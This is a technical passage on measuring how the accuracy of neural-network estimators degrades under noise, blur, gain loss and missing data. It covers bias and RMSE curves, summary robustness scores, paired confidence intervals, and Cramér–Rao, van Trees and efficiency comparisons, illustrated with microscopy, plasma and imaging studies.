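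On balance, a simulation predicts real performance best when it reproduces the physical cause of the degradation, which sharing a name with the real degradation doesn't guarantee. Most of this evidence concerns the ranking of many models. A tester with one frozen estimator needs a closer match, with simulated and real images producing the same error at the same physical severity. If the simulated error at a quarter of the exposure is 0.11 pixels and the real one is 0.15, the simulation omits a source of error that contributes about 0.10 pixels (√(0.15² − 0.11²)). That is nearly as large as the error from photon noise, and the tester should find its source before relying on the rest of the curve.

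## Measuring how accuracy falls

An estimator that reads 100 photons too low in every image can have the same error score as one whose readings scatter by 100 photons around the right value. Averaging many frames reduces the scatter but not the constant shift, so a tester needs to measure the two separately at each level of degradation.

### Bias, random error and total error

For image i, the error eᵢ is the estimate minus the correct answer. Over n test images at severity s, the bias B is the average error, and the variance V is the average squared distance of the errors from that bias. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) combines them:

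$$B(s)=\frac1n\sum_i e_i,\qquad V(s)=\frac1n\sum_i (e_i-B)^2,\qquad \mathrm{RMSE}(s)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2}=\sqrt{B^2+V}$$

The square root of V is the random error. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) uses RMSE alongside the mean squared error because RMSE has the same units as the quantity being measured.

Suppose the spot network estimates brightness as precisely as photon noise allows. For a 1,000-photon spot, its random error is √1,000, or about 32 photons. Then the digital gain, the factor by which the camera's software multiplies the recorded counts, drops by 10%. The average estimate falls to 900 photons, a bias of −100. The random error shrinks to about 28 photons, because the gain scales noise and signal together. The RMSE is √(100² + 28²), or about 104 photons. The estimated position doesn't change, because every pixel is fainter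 by the same factor.

| Gain loss | Bias (photons) | Random error (photons) | RMSE (photons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 1% | −10 | 31 | 33 |
| 2% | −20 | 31 | 37 |
| 5% | −50 | 30 | 58 |
| 10% | −100 | 28 | 104 |
| 20% | −200 | 25 | 202 |

Any one of these columns would be misleading on its own. The random error falls throughout, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the network. RMSE barely changes at first because the two errors combine as squares, so a bias of 10 photons adds little to a random error of 31. With 1,000 images, the bias can be measured to within about 1 photon, so a 1% drift is clear in the bias curve.

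A bias curve alone would not show the error caused by low light. Cutting the exposure to 9% and rescaling the image leaves the bias at zero but raises the random error to 105 photons, so the RMSE is almost the same as for the 10% gain loss. A user who knows the gain can remove the 100-photon bias caused by that loss by dividing by 0.9, but no such correction exists for photon noise.

RMSE is also sensitive to a few large errors. If 1% of the position estimates are off by 5 pixels and the rest have a typical error of 0.056 pixels, the RMSE is 0.5 pixels although the median error is 0.04 pixels. Plotting the median and the 95th percentile next to the RMSE shows whether all images got worse or only a few.

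### Steady rises and thresholds

Photon noise normally makes the error rise steadily as exposure falls. The random error is proportional to one over the square root of the exposure, so the degradation curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Part of this rise is unavoidable because a dimmer image contains less information.

Steady curves can still cross. In an older study, Shajkofci and Liebling (2020), in *Spatially-Variant CNN-based Point Spread Function Estimation for Blind Deconvolution and Depth Estimation*, trained networks to estimate the blur in microscope images. Some networks estimated the width of a Gaussian blur, and others the amount of defocus in a physical model of the lens. The score was

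$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{\mathrm{SD}^2}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the correct answers. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. The test used 10,000 images for each condition:

| Network | R² on clean images | R² under strong noise | Error on clean images | Error under strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian width | 0.99 | below 0.60 | 0.10 SD | over 0.63 SD |
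| Defocus | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.22 SD | 0.39 SD |

The network that was more accurate on clean images lost far more accuracy under noise. The two results are not fully comparable, because the networks estimated different quantities from differently blurred images. The noise scale was also arbitrary, so the result doesn't give a photon count at which the curves cross.

Neither uniform nor uneven changes in brightness harmed any of the networks. Networks based on ResNeXt did worse than those based on the older ResNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the opposite for classifiers on ImageNet-C, so a ranking from classification may not apply to measurement.

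As the signal weakens, the error in a position estimate often rises sharply at a threshold instead of growing steadily. *Statistics of the MLE and Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds* (2014) describes three regions for the arrival time of a signal pulse, the one-dimensional equivalent of the spot's position. With a strong signal, the error stays at the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can reach. Below a certain signal-to-noise ratio, the error rises drastically. With a very weak signal, the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible values.

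The jump happens because the program starts to fit peaks in the noise instead of the signal. Suppose a dim spot lies at the centre of a 15-pixel-wide image, and the fit normally has an RMSE of 0.2 pixels. A false peak can be anywhere across the width, so the RMSE for fits to false peaks is 4.3 pixels. If the program fits a false peak in 1% of images, the overall RMSE rises from 0.2 to 0.48 pixels, and at 10% it reaches 1.4. For signals that have several similar peaks of their own, the error has an additional region at intermediate noise, where the estimate often lands on the wrong peak.

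The error in brightness may not have a threshold. *Mean Square Error bounds for parameter estimation under model misspecification* (2015) simulated estimating a pulse's arrival time and amplitude. Only the error in arrival time had a threshold, because amplitude just scales the pulse, which makes estimating it a linear problem. The spot's position and brightness therefore need separate accuracy curves, with closely spaced severities around any threshold.

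### Errors that fall as images get worse

An estimator's error can also fall as image degradation increases. Fedorov (2026), in *Resolution Estimation of a Digital Holographic Microscope Using Neural Network Analysis*, trained networks to estimate the spectral width of a microscope's light source from holographic images. A wider spectrum blurs the image, so the estimate can be converted into a resolution. The dataset had 400 simulated images, made from four test patterns at 100 spectral widths between 0.05 and 20 nanometres. The best network had an average error of 0.68 nanometres on validation images.

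Fedorov then tested the network on images with kinds of noise absent from training. The average error was about 0.09 nanometres with speckle, a grainy interference pattern, and between 0.3 and 1.3 nanometres with photon noise, read noise and dark current. On noise-free images it was about 1.28 nanometres, among the largest errors. A tester who plotted only the change from the noise-free result would conclude that noise makes the network more accurate.

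Fedorov regards the noise-free error as a systematic bias, and attributes the good result with speckle to that noise's similarity to the interference effects in the training images. Alternatively, speckle may have shifted the estimates in the opposite direction to the bias, so that the two errors cancelled. Signed errors for the same images with and without speckle would distinguish these explanations. In general, when error falls as the degradation gets more severe, the tester should first check the clean result for bias.

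### Plateaus

At high severity the error often stops rising, commonly because the network gives nearly the same answer for every image. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, including noisy photographs, and found that the outputs moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best answer a network could give without using the input, which is the average of the training answers for a network trained on squared error and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier.

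Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the constants. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs.

A plateau in the error curve can easily be mistaken for robustness. Suppose the training spots are spread evenly from 500 to 1,500 photons. A network that ignores the image and always answers 1,000 has an RMSE of 289 photons on those spots. But if every test spot has exactly 1,000 photons, as in the running example, the same network has an error of zero. A network that moved toward that answer as the images became unreadable would show a falling error. Test images therefore need true photon counts that cover the whole training range.

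The tester can then plot the estimates against the correct answers at each severity and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that the estimates change one-for-one with the correct answers on average, and a slope of 0 means that they don't change with them. The tester can also draw a horizontal line on the degradation curve at the standard deviation of the correct answers. If the curve levels off at that line, the estimator is doing no better than guessing the same value every time.

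The slope usually drops before the plateau. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) analyses models trained on noisy inputs, whose estimates are too low for high values and too high for low ones. In the simplest case, where one noisy measurement predicts one quantity, the slope is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\mathrm{range}})^2}$$

where σₓ is the noise in the input and σ_range is the spread of the true input values. If they are equal, the slope is 1/2. A 1,400-photon spot then comes out at 1,200 on average and a 600-photon spot at 800, yet the average bias over all spots is zero. This isn't necessarily a fault, because moving uncertain estimates towards the average reduces the RMSE. With noise and spread both at 289 photons, it reduces the RMSE from 289 to 204. It does matter to a user who wants to compare bright molecules with dim ones.

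In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, Gupta (2026) found a particularly clear plateau, though with sensor signals instead of images. The data come from TokaMark, a benchmark built on recordings from a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Four models used 150 milliseconds of sensor readings to predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later. Gupta trained them on 200 plasma pulses and tested them on 2,420 short recordings from 50 other pulses. Gupta measured error as RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the correct answers, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1.

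One of the models, an LSTM (a network that processes readings in time order), had an error of 0.496 on complete data. Replacing the last fifth of each recording with zeros raised the error by 212%, to about 1.55, and longer gaps raised it no further. A test that started with a gap of one fifth would therefore have produced a flat curve. An error of 1.55 is also worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the average. If the LSTM's output was nearly constant at these gaps, it must have been about 1.2 standard deviations from the average (√(1.55² − 1)).

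The same study used the predictions to warn of disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes its confinement. An alarm sounded when the predicted current fell below a threshold. With the last quarter of the readings set to zero, the LSTM gave no warning in any of the 50 test pulses. When Gupta filled the gap with each sensor's average instead, the LSTM gave a warning in all 50. But every test pulse ended in a disruption, so an alarm that always sounded would have done just as well. As Gupta acknowledges, the test set can't provide a false-alarm rate, and without one a perfect detection rate is weak evidence of robustness.

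### Summary scores

ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates for each classifier, and most papers reduce them to one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. If E is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

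The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. The relative version first subtracts the clean error from every term, so it measures how much error the corruptions add:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

The two scores can rank networks differently. AlexNet has 100% on both by definition. The later network ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption adds slightly more to its error rate than to AlexNet's. On clean images, the error rates are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for someone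 who only wants correct labels.

For software that counts people in photographs, Hasan and Peng adapted these scores to numerical estimates. They averaged the absolute error over all corruptions and severities, then expressed the increase as a percentage of the clean error:

$$\mathrm{RD}=100\times\frac{\bar E_{\mathrm{corrupted}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}}{E_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The percentage increase in error depends heavily on the clean error. The median clean error of Hasan and Peng's 26 models was 7.9 people on one dataset and 63 on another, so eight extra miscounted people would be a 100% increase on the first dataset and a 13% increase on the second. A model that is already poor on clean images can also have a small percentage increase. Hasan and Peng therefore report the clean error, the corrupted error and the percentage together.

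*Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (Kazimi and Sandfeld, 2026) shows how much these measures can differ. The study used 4D-STEM, an electron microscopy technique that records a diffraction pattern at every point of a sample. Each network first trained on altered copies of unlabelled patterns, then learned to estimate a crystal's orientation from simulated patterns. The alterations were either ones commonly used for photographs, such as mirror flips, or ones chosen to match the physics of the microscope.

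Kazimi and Sandfeld then varied the detector gain from 0.8 to 1.2 and blurred the patterns by up to 2 pixels, without retraining. Over the whole gain range, the error of a network pretrained with DINOv2 stayed near 5° with the physics-based alterations and above 10° with the photographic ones, so the error can be high even when it barely changes with gain.

Under blur, the ranking depended on the measure. The DINOv2 values below are approximate.

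| Pretraining method | Alterations | No blur | Blur of 2 pixels | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | physics-based | 1.8° | 5.7° | 4° | 3.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | photographic | 1.9° | 7.0° | 5° | 3.8 |
| DINOv2 | physics-based | 5° | 16° | 11° | 3.2 |
| DINOv2 | photographic | 11° | 26° | 15° | 2.4 |

The least accurate network has the smallest ratio. Both masked autoencoders have larger ratios than both DINOv2 networks, although they are far more accurate at every blur level. Kazimi and Sandfeld conclude that the physics-based alterations make performance decline more gracefully. For DINOv2, the increase in error in degrees supports this, but the ratio does not. A microscopist who needs an orientation to within 10° can ignore the ratios, because only the masked autoencoders keep their average error below 10°.

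Averages over individual patterns can also be misleading, because a small share of much larger errors can raise the mean above almost all of the individual errors. For example, on unblurred patterns, the DINOv2 network with physics-based alterations had a mean error of 5.6° over three training runs, although 91% of its estimates were within 5°.

Gupta proposes a robustness score that averages the ratio of clean to corrupted error over a set S of failure scenarios:

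$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{\mathrm{NRMSE}_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\mathrm{NRMSE}_s}$$

NRMSE is the normalised error described earlier. A score of 1 means that the failures had no effect.

| Model | Clean error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.494 | 0.841 |
| LSTM | 0.496 | 0.808 |
| Transformer | 0.470 | 0.765 |
| Convolutional network | 0.528 | 0.764 |

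The transformer was the most accurate model on clean data but had nearly the lowest robustness score. The LSTM had the second-highest score, even though its accuracy collapsed when the latest readings were missing. The score hardly penalises such a collapse, because each scenario's ratio lies between 0 and 1 unless the failure reduces the error. Doubling the error lowers the ratio to 0.5, and a tenfold increase lowers it only to 0.1. The LSTM's collapse counts as 0.32, while scenarios that did it no harm, such as losing the earliest readings, count as 1 and raise the average. XGBoost's first place is also uncertain, because its test for gaps may have been milder. XGBoost works on summary statistics, so Gupta imitated gaps by altering a few of those statistics instead of removing readings.

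The effect of averaging is easiest to see with invented numbers. Here are position errors in pixels for two spot networks and an older reference network:

| Network | Clean | Photon noise | Blur | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The summary scores for A and B are:

| Score | A | B | Better |
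|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corrupted error | 0.30 pixels | 0.28 pixels | B |
| Mean corruption error | 53% | 75% | A |
| Increase over clean error | 500% | 100% | B |
| Robustness score | 0.36 | 0.57 | B |

Network A is at least twice as accurate as B on clean, noisy and blurred images, but its error with missing data is so large that B has the better plain average. The mean corruption error gives that failure less weight because the reference network's error with missing data was even larger. If that reference error were 0.20 pixels instead of 1.00, B would also have the better mean corruption error, at 133% against 147% for A, even though neither A nor B had changed.

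A geometric mean, which multiplies the errors and takes a root, ranks the networks in the same order whatever the reference. Network A's geometric mean is 0.19 pixels and B's is 0.26, and dividing both by the same reference doesn't change which is lower. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of sensor failures, uses geometric means to combine results across datasets. It also reports each kind of failure separately, because a model that does best under one can be among the worst affected under another.

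Other benchmarks use several scores for different purposes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about images under 49 corruptions. It ranks the models by mCE, but uses the worst drop in accuracy and the rate of severe failures to judge the risk of deploying them. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) also reports the error in the worst scenario separately from the averages.

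For a single instrument, the most useful average weights each condition by how often it occurs. If 80% of the frames on record are clean, 10% are dim, 9% are blurred and 1% have missing data, the overall RMSE (the square root of the weighted average of the squared errors) is 0.09 pixels for A and 0.16 for B. A is the better choice for that instrument, provided the user can detect and discard the frames with missing data.

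### Confidence intervals for paired images

Because every severity uses the same test images, the tester can calculate the change for each image separately. To measure a change in bias, let dᵢ be the error on the degraded copy minus the error on the clean image. The 95% confidence interval for the average change is

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where s_d is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. For a change in mean absolute error or mean squared error, dᵢ is the difference between the absolute or squared errors. To compare two estimators at one severity, it is the difference between their errors on the same degraded image. With few images the multiplier is larger, for example 2.26 for ten.

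Suppose the tester applies the 10% loss of digital gain to 1,000 recorded frames of the spot. Each brightness estimate falls by 10%. The changes average −100 photons with a standard deviation of about 3, so the interval is −100 ± 0.2 photons. With separate sets of 1,000 clean and 1,000 degraded frames, the margin would be ± 2.6 photons.

Pairing helps less when the two copies share less of their noise. After thinning to a quarter of the photons, the brightness errors on the full and thinned frames have a correlation of 0.5. A blurred copy needs a new noise draw, because blur comes before noise. If all the spots are equally hard to locate, the errors on the two copies are then independent and pairing gives no advantage.

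For a change in RMSE, the tester can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set:

1. Draw n images at random from the n test images, allowing repeats, and keep each image's clean and degraded errors together.
2. Calculate the change in RMSE for this sample.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If each scene has several noise draws, the tester should resample whole scenes, because draws of one scene are not independent evidence about other scenes. For fixed banding, the tester should likewise resample by pattern, because a thousand images made with ten simulated column patterns provide only ten independent examples of banding.

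Testing many conditions will also produce some false alarms. Among 25 independent comparisons where nothing has changed, about one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance. Raising the standard-error multiplier from 1.96 to 3.09 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

All these intervals apply to one frozen network. Showing that one design is more robust than another also requires several training runs of each. Gupta trained each model once, so the difference between robustness scores of 0.765 and 0.764 is meaningless. Kazimi and Sandfeld trained each of their models three times. Across those runs, the DINOv2 network with photographic alterations had an average error of 9.9° on clean images, with a standard deviation of about 1°.

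## Separating lost information from estimator failure

A degradation curve shows how much the error rises, but not how much of the rise a better estimator could have avoided. At a quarter of the exposure, even the best possible estimator's error doubles. A network whose error also doubles is doing as well as before relative to that estimator, but one whose error grows fivefold is failing. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know the smallest error any estimator could reach at each severity.

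### Fisher information and the Cramér–Rao bound

Fisher information measures how strongly the data depend on the quantity of interest, compared with the noise. If moving the spot slightly changes the pixel counts by much more than their random variation, the image contains a lot of information about position. For a quantity θ and an image z with probability p(z; θ), the definition is

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(z;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

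For one pixel with a Poisson count k and an expected count μ, the logarithm of the probability is k ln μ − μ − ln k!. Its derivative is (k − μ)/μ times ∂μ/∂θ. Since the average of (k − μ)² is μ, the pixel contributes (∂μ/∂θ)²/μ, and the contributions of independent pixels add up:

$$I(\theta)=\sum_i\frac{1}{\mu_i}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_i}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}$$

The Cramér–Rao bound is the inverse of this sum, 1/I, and no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance. *Effect of Pixelation on the Parameter Estimation of Single Molecule Trajectories* points out that the bound depends only on the statistical model of the data, so it is the same for a network, a least-squares fit or any other method.

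For the example's spot, suppose that there is no background and that the pixels are much smaller than the spot. Moving the spot to the right then changes each expected count at the rate μ(x − x₀)/σ², and the sum becomes

$$I(x_0)=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i\,(x_i-x_0)^2}{\sigma^4}=\frac{N\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}=\frac{N}{\sigma^2}$$

The smallest possible standard error in position is therefore σ/√N, the spot's width divided by the square root of the photon count. This is 0.041 pixels at 1,000 photons and 0.13 pixels at 100. The same calculation for brightness gives √N, or 32 photons for the 1,000-photon spot. The example's pixels are not much smaller than the spot, but accounting for their size raises the position bound at 1,000 photons only to 0.042 pixels.

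With several unknown quantities, the information becomes a matrix, and the bounds are the diagonal entries of its inverse. If the object's shape has no formula, the tester can simulate the expected counts with the object shifted slightly each way and estimate the derivative from the difference. *Single-shot self-supervised object detection in microscopy* did this to evaluate a network that finds particles, simulating the expected counts at ten times the resolution of the test images.

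### How each degradation changes the bound

Information is proportional to exposure, so cutting exposure to a quarter doubles the bound. Blurring a 1.3-pixel spot with a Gaussian of the same width widens it to 1.84 pixels. This halves the information and raises the bound at 1,000 photons from 0.041 to 0.058 pixels.

Babcock and colleagues include each pixel's sensitivity in the formula, so a missing pixel can be treated as one with zero sensitivity, which adds nothing to the sum. If a random share p of the pixels is missing, each term remains with probability 1 − p, so the expected information falls to 1 − p of its original value. Losing 20% of the pixels raises the bound to about 0.046 pixels. The loss varies from image to image because a few pixels on the flanks of the spot contribute most of the information about its position. With 20% missing, between 72% and 88% of the information typically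 remains. These results assume that the estimator is told which pixels are missing.

Background light adds noise without adding anything that depends on the spot's position. It increases μ in the denominator of each term and leaves the derivative alone. Dim spots suffer far more than bright ones:

| Photons from the spot | No background | 1 background photon per pixel | 10 background photons per pixel |
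|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.041 pixels | 0.044 pixels | 0.054 pixels |
| 100 | 0.13 pixels | 0.17 pixels | 0.32 pixels |

Read noise has nearly the same effect. Babcock and colleagues add its variance to the expected count, so they treat a read noise of 2 photons as 4 extra background photons per pixel.

Many laboratories use a shortcut for the position variance, which *Depth-enhanced molecular imaging with two-photon oblique plane microscopy* applies to single molecules. With lengths measured in pixels, it is

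$$\frac{\sigma^2+\frac{1}{12}}{N}+\frac{8\pi\sigma^4 b}{N^2}$$

The shortcut is convenient, but the bound it gives is slightly too low. At 1,000 photons and 10 background photons per pixel, it gives 0.050 pixels, so a perfect estimator would appear to be only about 80% efficient.

Some degradations remove no information. A known digital gain or column pattern can be undone exactly, apart from rounding and clipping, so the bound does not change and any increase in error comes from the network.

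### Efficiency

Efficiency is the bound on the variance divided by the variance that the tester observes:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{1/I}{V}$$

An efficient estimator has an efficiency of 100% and uses all the information in the data. The least-squares fit from the earlier examples has a typical error of 0.056 pixels, against a bound of 0.042. Its efficiency is therefore 56%, which makes it as precise as an efficient estimator with 560 photons. The fit treats every pixel as equally noisy, although bright pixels vary more than dim ones. A maximum-likelihood fit, which chooses the position that makes the observed counts most probable, does better. According to *Quantifying the minimum localization uncertainty of image scanning localization microscopy*, it attains the bound from about 100 photons upwards. If it misses the bound on bright simulated spots, then either the simulation or the calculation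 contains a mistake.

Suppose the spot network gives these results as the light falls:

| Photons | Bound (pixels) | Random error (pixels) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 91% |
| 250 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.130 | 0.137 | 90% |

The error more than triples, but the efficiency stays at about 90%. Almost the whole rise comes from the missing photons, and no amount of retraining would remove it. The same network might respond to blur quite differently, here at a constant 1,000 photons:

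| Blur (pixels) | Bound (pixels) | Random error (pixels) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 91% |
| 0.65 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 84% |
| 1.3 | 0.058 | 0.082 | 50% |
| 2.6 | 0.092 | 0.300 | 9% |

At a blur of 1.3 pixels, the error is about the same as at 250 photons, but the cause is different. The variance is 3.6 times its value on clean images. Lost information accounts for a factor of 2, and the fall in the network's efficiency from 91% to 50% accounts for the other factor of 1.8. At 2.6 pixels, the information falls to a fifth of its clean value, and the fall in efficiency multiplies the variance by almost 10. Better training could recover much of the lost efficiency.

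The tester should compute the observed variance from repeated noise draws at the same true position, then average it over many positions. If the tester pools errors from different positions, any bias that changes with position looks like random error. With 1,000 errors, an efficiency near 100% is uncertain by about 4 or 5 percentage points, so a value of 103% may be due to chance.

An older comparison shows why efficiency has to appear next to bias. Lin, Mos and colleagues (2023), in *Coupling a Recurrent Neural Network to SPAD TCSPC Systems*, estimated fluorescence lifetime, the average time that molecules take to emit light after a laser pulse. They compared an LSTM that reads photon arrival times with the centre-of-mass method, which averages those times. With 1,024 photons and no background light, both had almost the smallest possible variance. Their total errors over lifetimes of 0.2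 to 5 nanoseconds were:

| Background photons | LSTM, RMSE | Centre of mass, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 ns | 0.09 ns |
| 1% | 0.10 ns | 0.24 ns |
| 5% | 0.11 ns | 1.07 ns |

The bound rose only slightly with background, so nearly all of the centre-of-mass method's added error came from the method rather than from lost information. Most of that error was bias. Background photons arrive evenly over the 50 nanoseconds between pulses, on average 25 nanoseconds after a pulse, so a 5% share of background photons raises the mean arrival time by about 1.1 nanoseconds. At a lifetime of 2.5 nanoseconds, the method's random error rose only to about that of a least-squares fit, so an efficiency calculated from the variance alone would have missed most of the failure. The comparison somewhat favours the LSTM, because Lin and colleagues trained it on background levels from 0 to 10% for the tests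 with background.

### Estimators that seem to beat the bound

The Cramér–Rao bound covers only unbiased estimators, which excludes networks that move uncertain answers towards the training average.

Suppose the molecules in training have a mean brightness of 1,000 photons with a standard deviation of 100. The tester cuts the exposure to 10% and rescales the images, which raises the bound on brightness to 100 photons. An estimator now minimizes squared error by halving every deviation from 1,000. This leaves a random error of only 50 photons at any fixed brightness, so the efficiency appears to be 400%.

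A version of the bound for biased estimators removes the illusion. Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, give it as

$$V\ \ge\ \frac{1}{I(\theta)}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}$$

The derivative is the slope of the estimates against the correct answers, which is 1/2 here, so the bound on the random error becomes 50 photons and the efficiency becomes 100%. The tester can divide the random error at each severity by the measured slope before calculating the efficiency, unless the slope is close to zero.

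Basu (2026), in *Beyond the BLUE I*, made this correction for a ResNet that measures the brightness of astronomical sources of known shape and position. For Gaussian noise with known covariance, the matched filter, a classical method that takes a weighted sum of the pixels, already reaches the Cramér–Rao bound. Once Basu had divided out the shrinkage, the network was 6 to 15% less efficient than the filter.

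The matched filter is a poor reference, though, when the noise pattern changes from image to image. In one of Basu's simulations, the balance between coarse and fine noise varied, and the images contained enough information to cut the filter's variance by a factor of 10.2. The network cut it by a factor of 1.8, which clearly beat the filter but was less than a fifth of the possible gain. Banding and drift that differ between frames can cause the same problem, so a tester who compares a network only with a classical fit may not notice that the network could do much better.

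Shrinkage can be a practical problem in magnetic resonance imaging. Mao, Flassbeck and Assländer (2023) warn in *Bias-Reduced Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation in Quantitative MRI* that a network trained on squared error beats an efficient estimator only for tissue close to the training average, which may not describe a patient with a disease. They trained networks on 200 copies of each measurement with different random noise, and penalized bias and any variance above the bound. Bias fell for most quantities, while the variance rose to roughly the bound.

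*Per-Bundle Statistical Limits and Learned-Prior Inversion in Multiplexed X-ray Imaging* (Besson, 2026) separates lost information from estimator failure in a proposed body scanner where three X-ray sources illuminate one detector at once. Each group of five readings mixes X-rays from three paths through the body. When the paths absorb equally, the readings retain 43% of the information from a single-source measurement for the two outer paths and 23% for the middle one. No algorithm can recover the rest from those five readings alone. A conventional estimator came within a few percent of this limit on the outer paths, but fell short on the middle path when few photons arrived.

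A network trained on one patient's anatomy reduced the middle path's noise even below that of a single-source scan at equal dose. Besson attributes this to interpolation within that anatomy and does not count it as a real dose reduction. The network failed on unfamiliar data that did not match its prior.

Even a limit on the allowed answers can produce the effect. *Flux Compensation as a Prerequisite for Temporal CT* (2026) tested an estimator for this type of scanner that could return only values between 0 and 9.5. For strongly absorbed rays, its random error was 0.31 times the bound because the limits restricted the spread of its answers. With more photons the ratio rose to 1.12, so the estimator looked worse even though its measurements were more reliable. The paper treats the ratio as descriptive only, since the calculated bound is inflated when almost no photons arrive. A spot network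 that cannot return a position outside the image has a similar advantage on very dim spots.

### The van Trees bound

The van Trees bound, or Bayesian Cramér–Rao bound, includes what an estimator can know before it sees the image. *Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound Estimation with Score-Based Models* (2023) describes it as the generalisation that covers Bayesian estimators. If the true values follow a distribution π(θ), the mean squared error over that whole distribution satisfies

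$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\right]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[I(\theta)]+I_\pi},\qquad I_\pi=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d\ln\pi}{d\theta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The prior adds its information to that of the data. *A common framework for single-molecule localization using sequential structured illumination* (2021) uses the same addition for the position of a molecule. For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation S, the prior information is 1/S². In the brightness example, S and the noise are both 100 photons, so the bound is 71 photons. The network that halves every deviation has the same total error, so no estimator can do better by this measure.

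For position, suppose again that the molecules scatter around the centre of the image by 2 pixels. The prior then contributes 0.25 units of information, while a 1,000-photon spot without background contributes about 590, so the two bounds are nearly equal. A 10-photon spot on a background of 10 photons per pixel contributes only 0.13, which gives a Cramér–Rao bound of 2.7 pixels and a van Trees bound of 1.6 pixels. A network that always outputs the centre, regardless of the image, has an error of 2 pixels, which is below the Cramér–Rao bound.

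The same addition applies when an instrument setting is known only roughly. If the gain is uncertain by 5%, that uncertainty combines with photon noise of 3.2% to give an error of at least about 5.9%, or 59 photons, in the brightness of a 1,000-photon spot. Averaging more frames at the same gain can't bring the error below 50 photons.

The van Trees bound applies to the error averaged over the test distribution, so the tester has to compare it with the total error, including bias, averaged over the same distribution. The formula also requires a density that falls smoothly to zero at its ends, which rules out a flat distribution with sharp edges. *Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound Estimation with Score-Based Models* trains a network to estimate the prior's contribution to the bound when only example values are available.

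Neither bound accounts for false peaks, because both depend on how the probability of the data changes when the spot moves slightly. They are therefore too optimistic below the threshold where programs start to fit peaks in the noise, and even the best estimator has low efficiency there. *Certain uncertainty* (2016) adds that the bound describes the average information in images from a given model, not the uncertainty of one particular image.

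### Networks trained for one severity

For many instruments, nobody can write down the probability of an image, so the formula for Fisher information can't be used. One substitute is to train a separate network for each severity of degradation and use its error as the reference.

*Estimating differential pistons for the Extremely Large Telescope using focal plane imaging* (Janin-Potiron, Gray and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulations of the telescope, which is still under construction. The supports in front of one of its mirrors divide the light into six segments, and a height difference between segments blurs the image. The paper's network estimates this difference from pictures of a star. Always guessing the average would give an error of 337 nanometres. A network trained on single frames, with atmospheric turbulence but no detector noise, had an error of 74 nanometres, and one trained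 on averages of 13 frames had an error of 22 nanometres.

The 13-frame network matched the dedicated networks on averages of more than 13 frames. On single frames, its error was nearly 30 nanometres larger than the dedicated network's, making it about half as efficient. Most of the rise in its error from 22 to roughly 104 nanometres was therefore unavoidable for this design, and the rest came from the mismatch with its training data.

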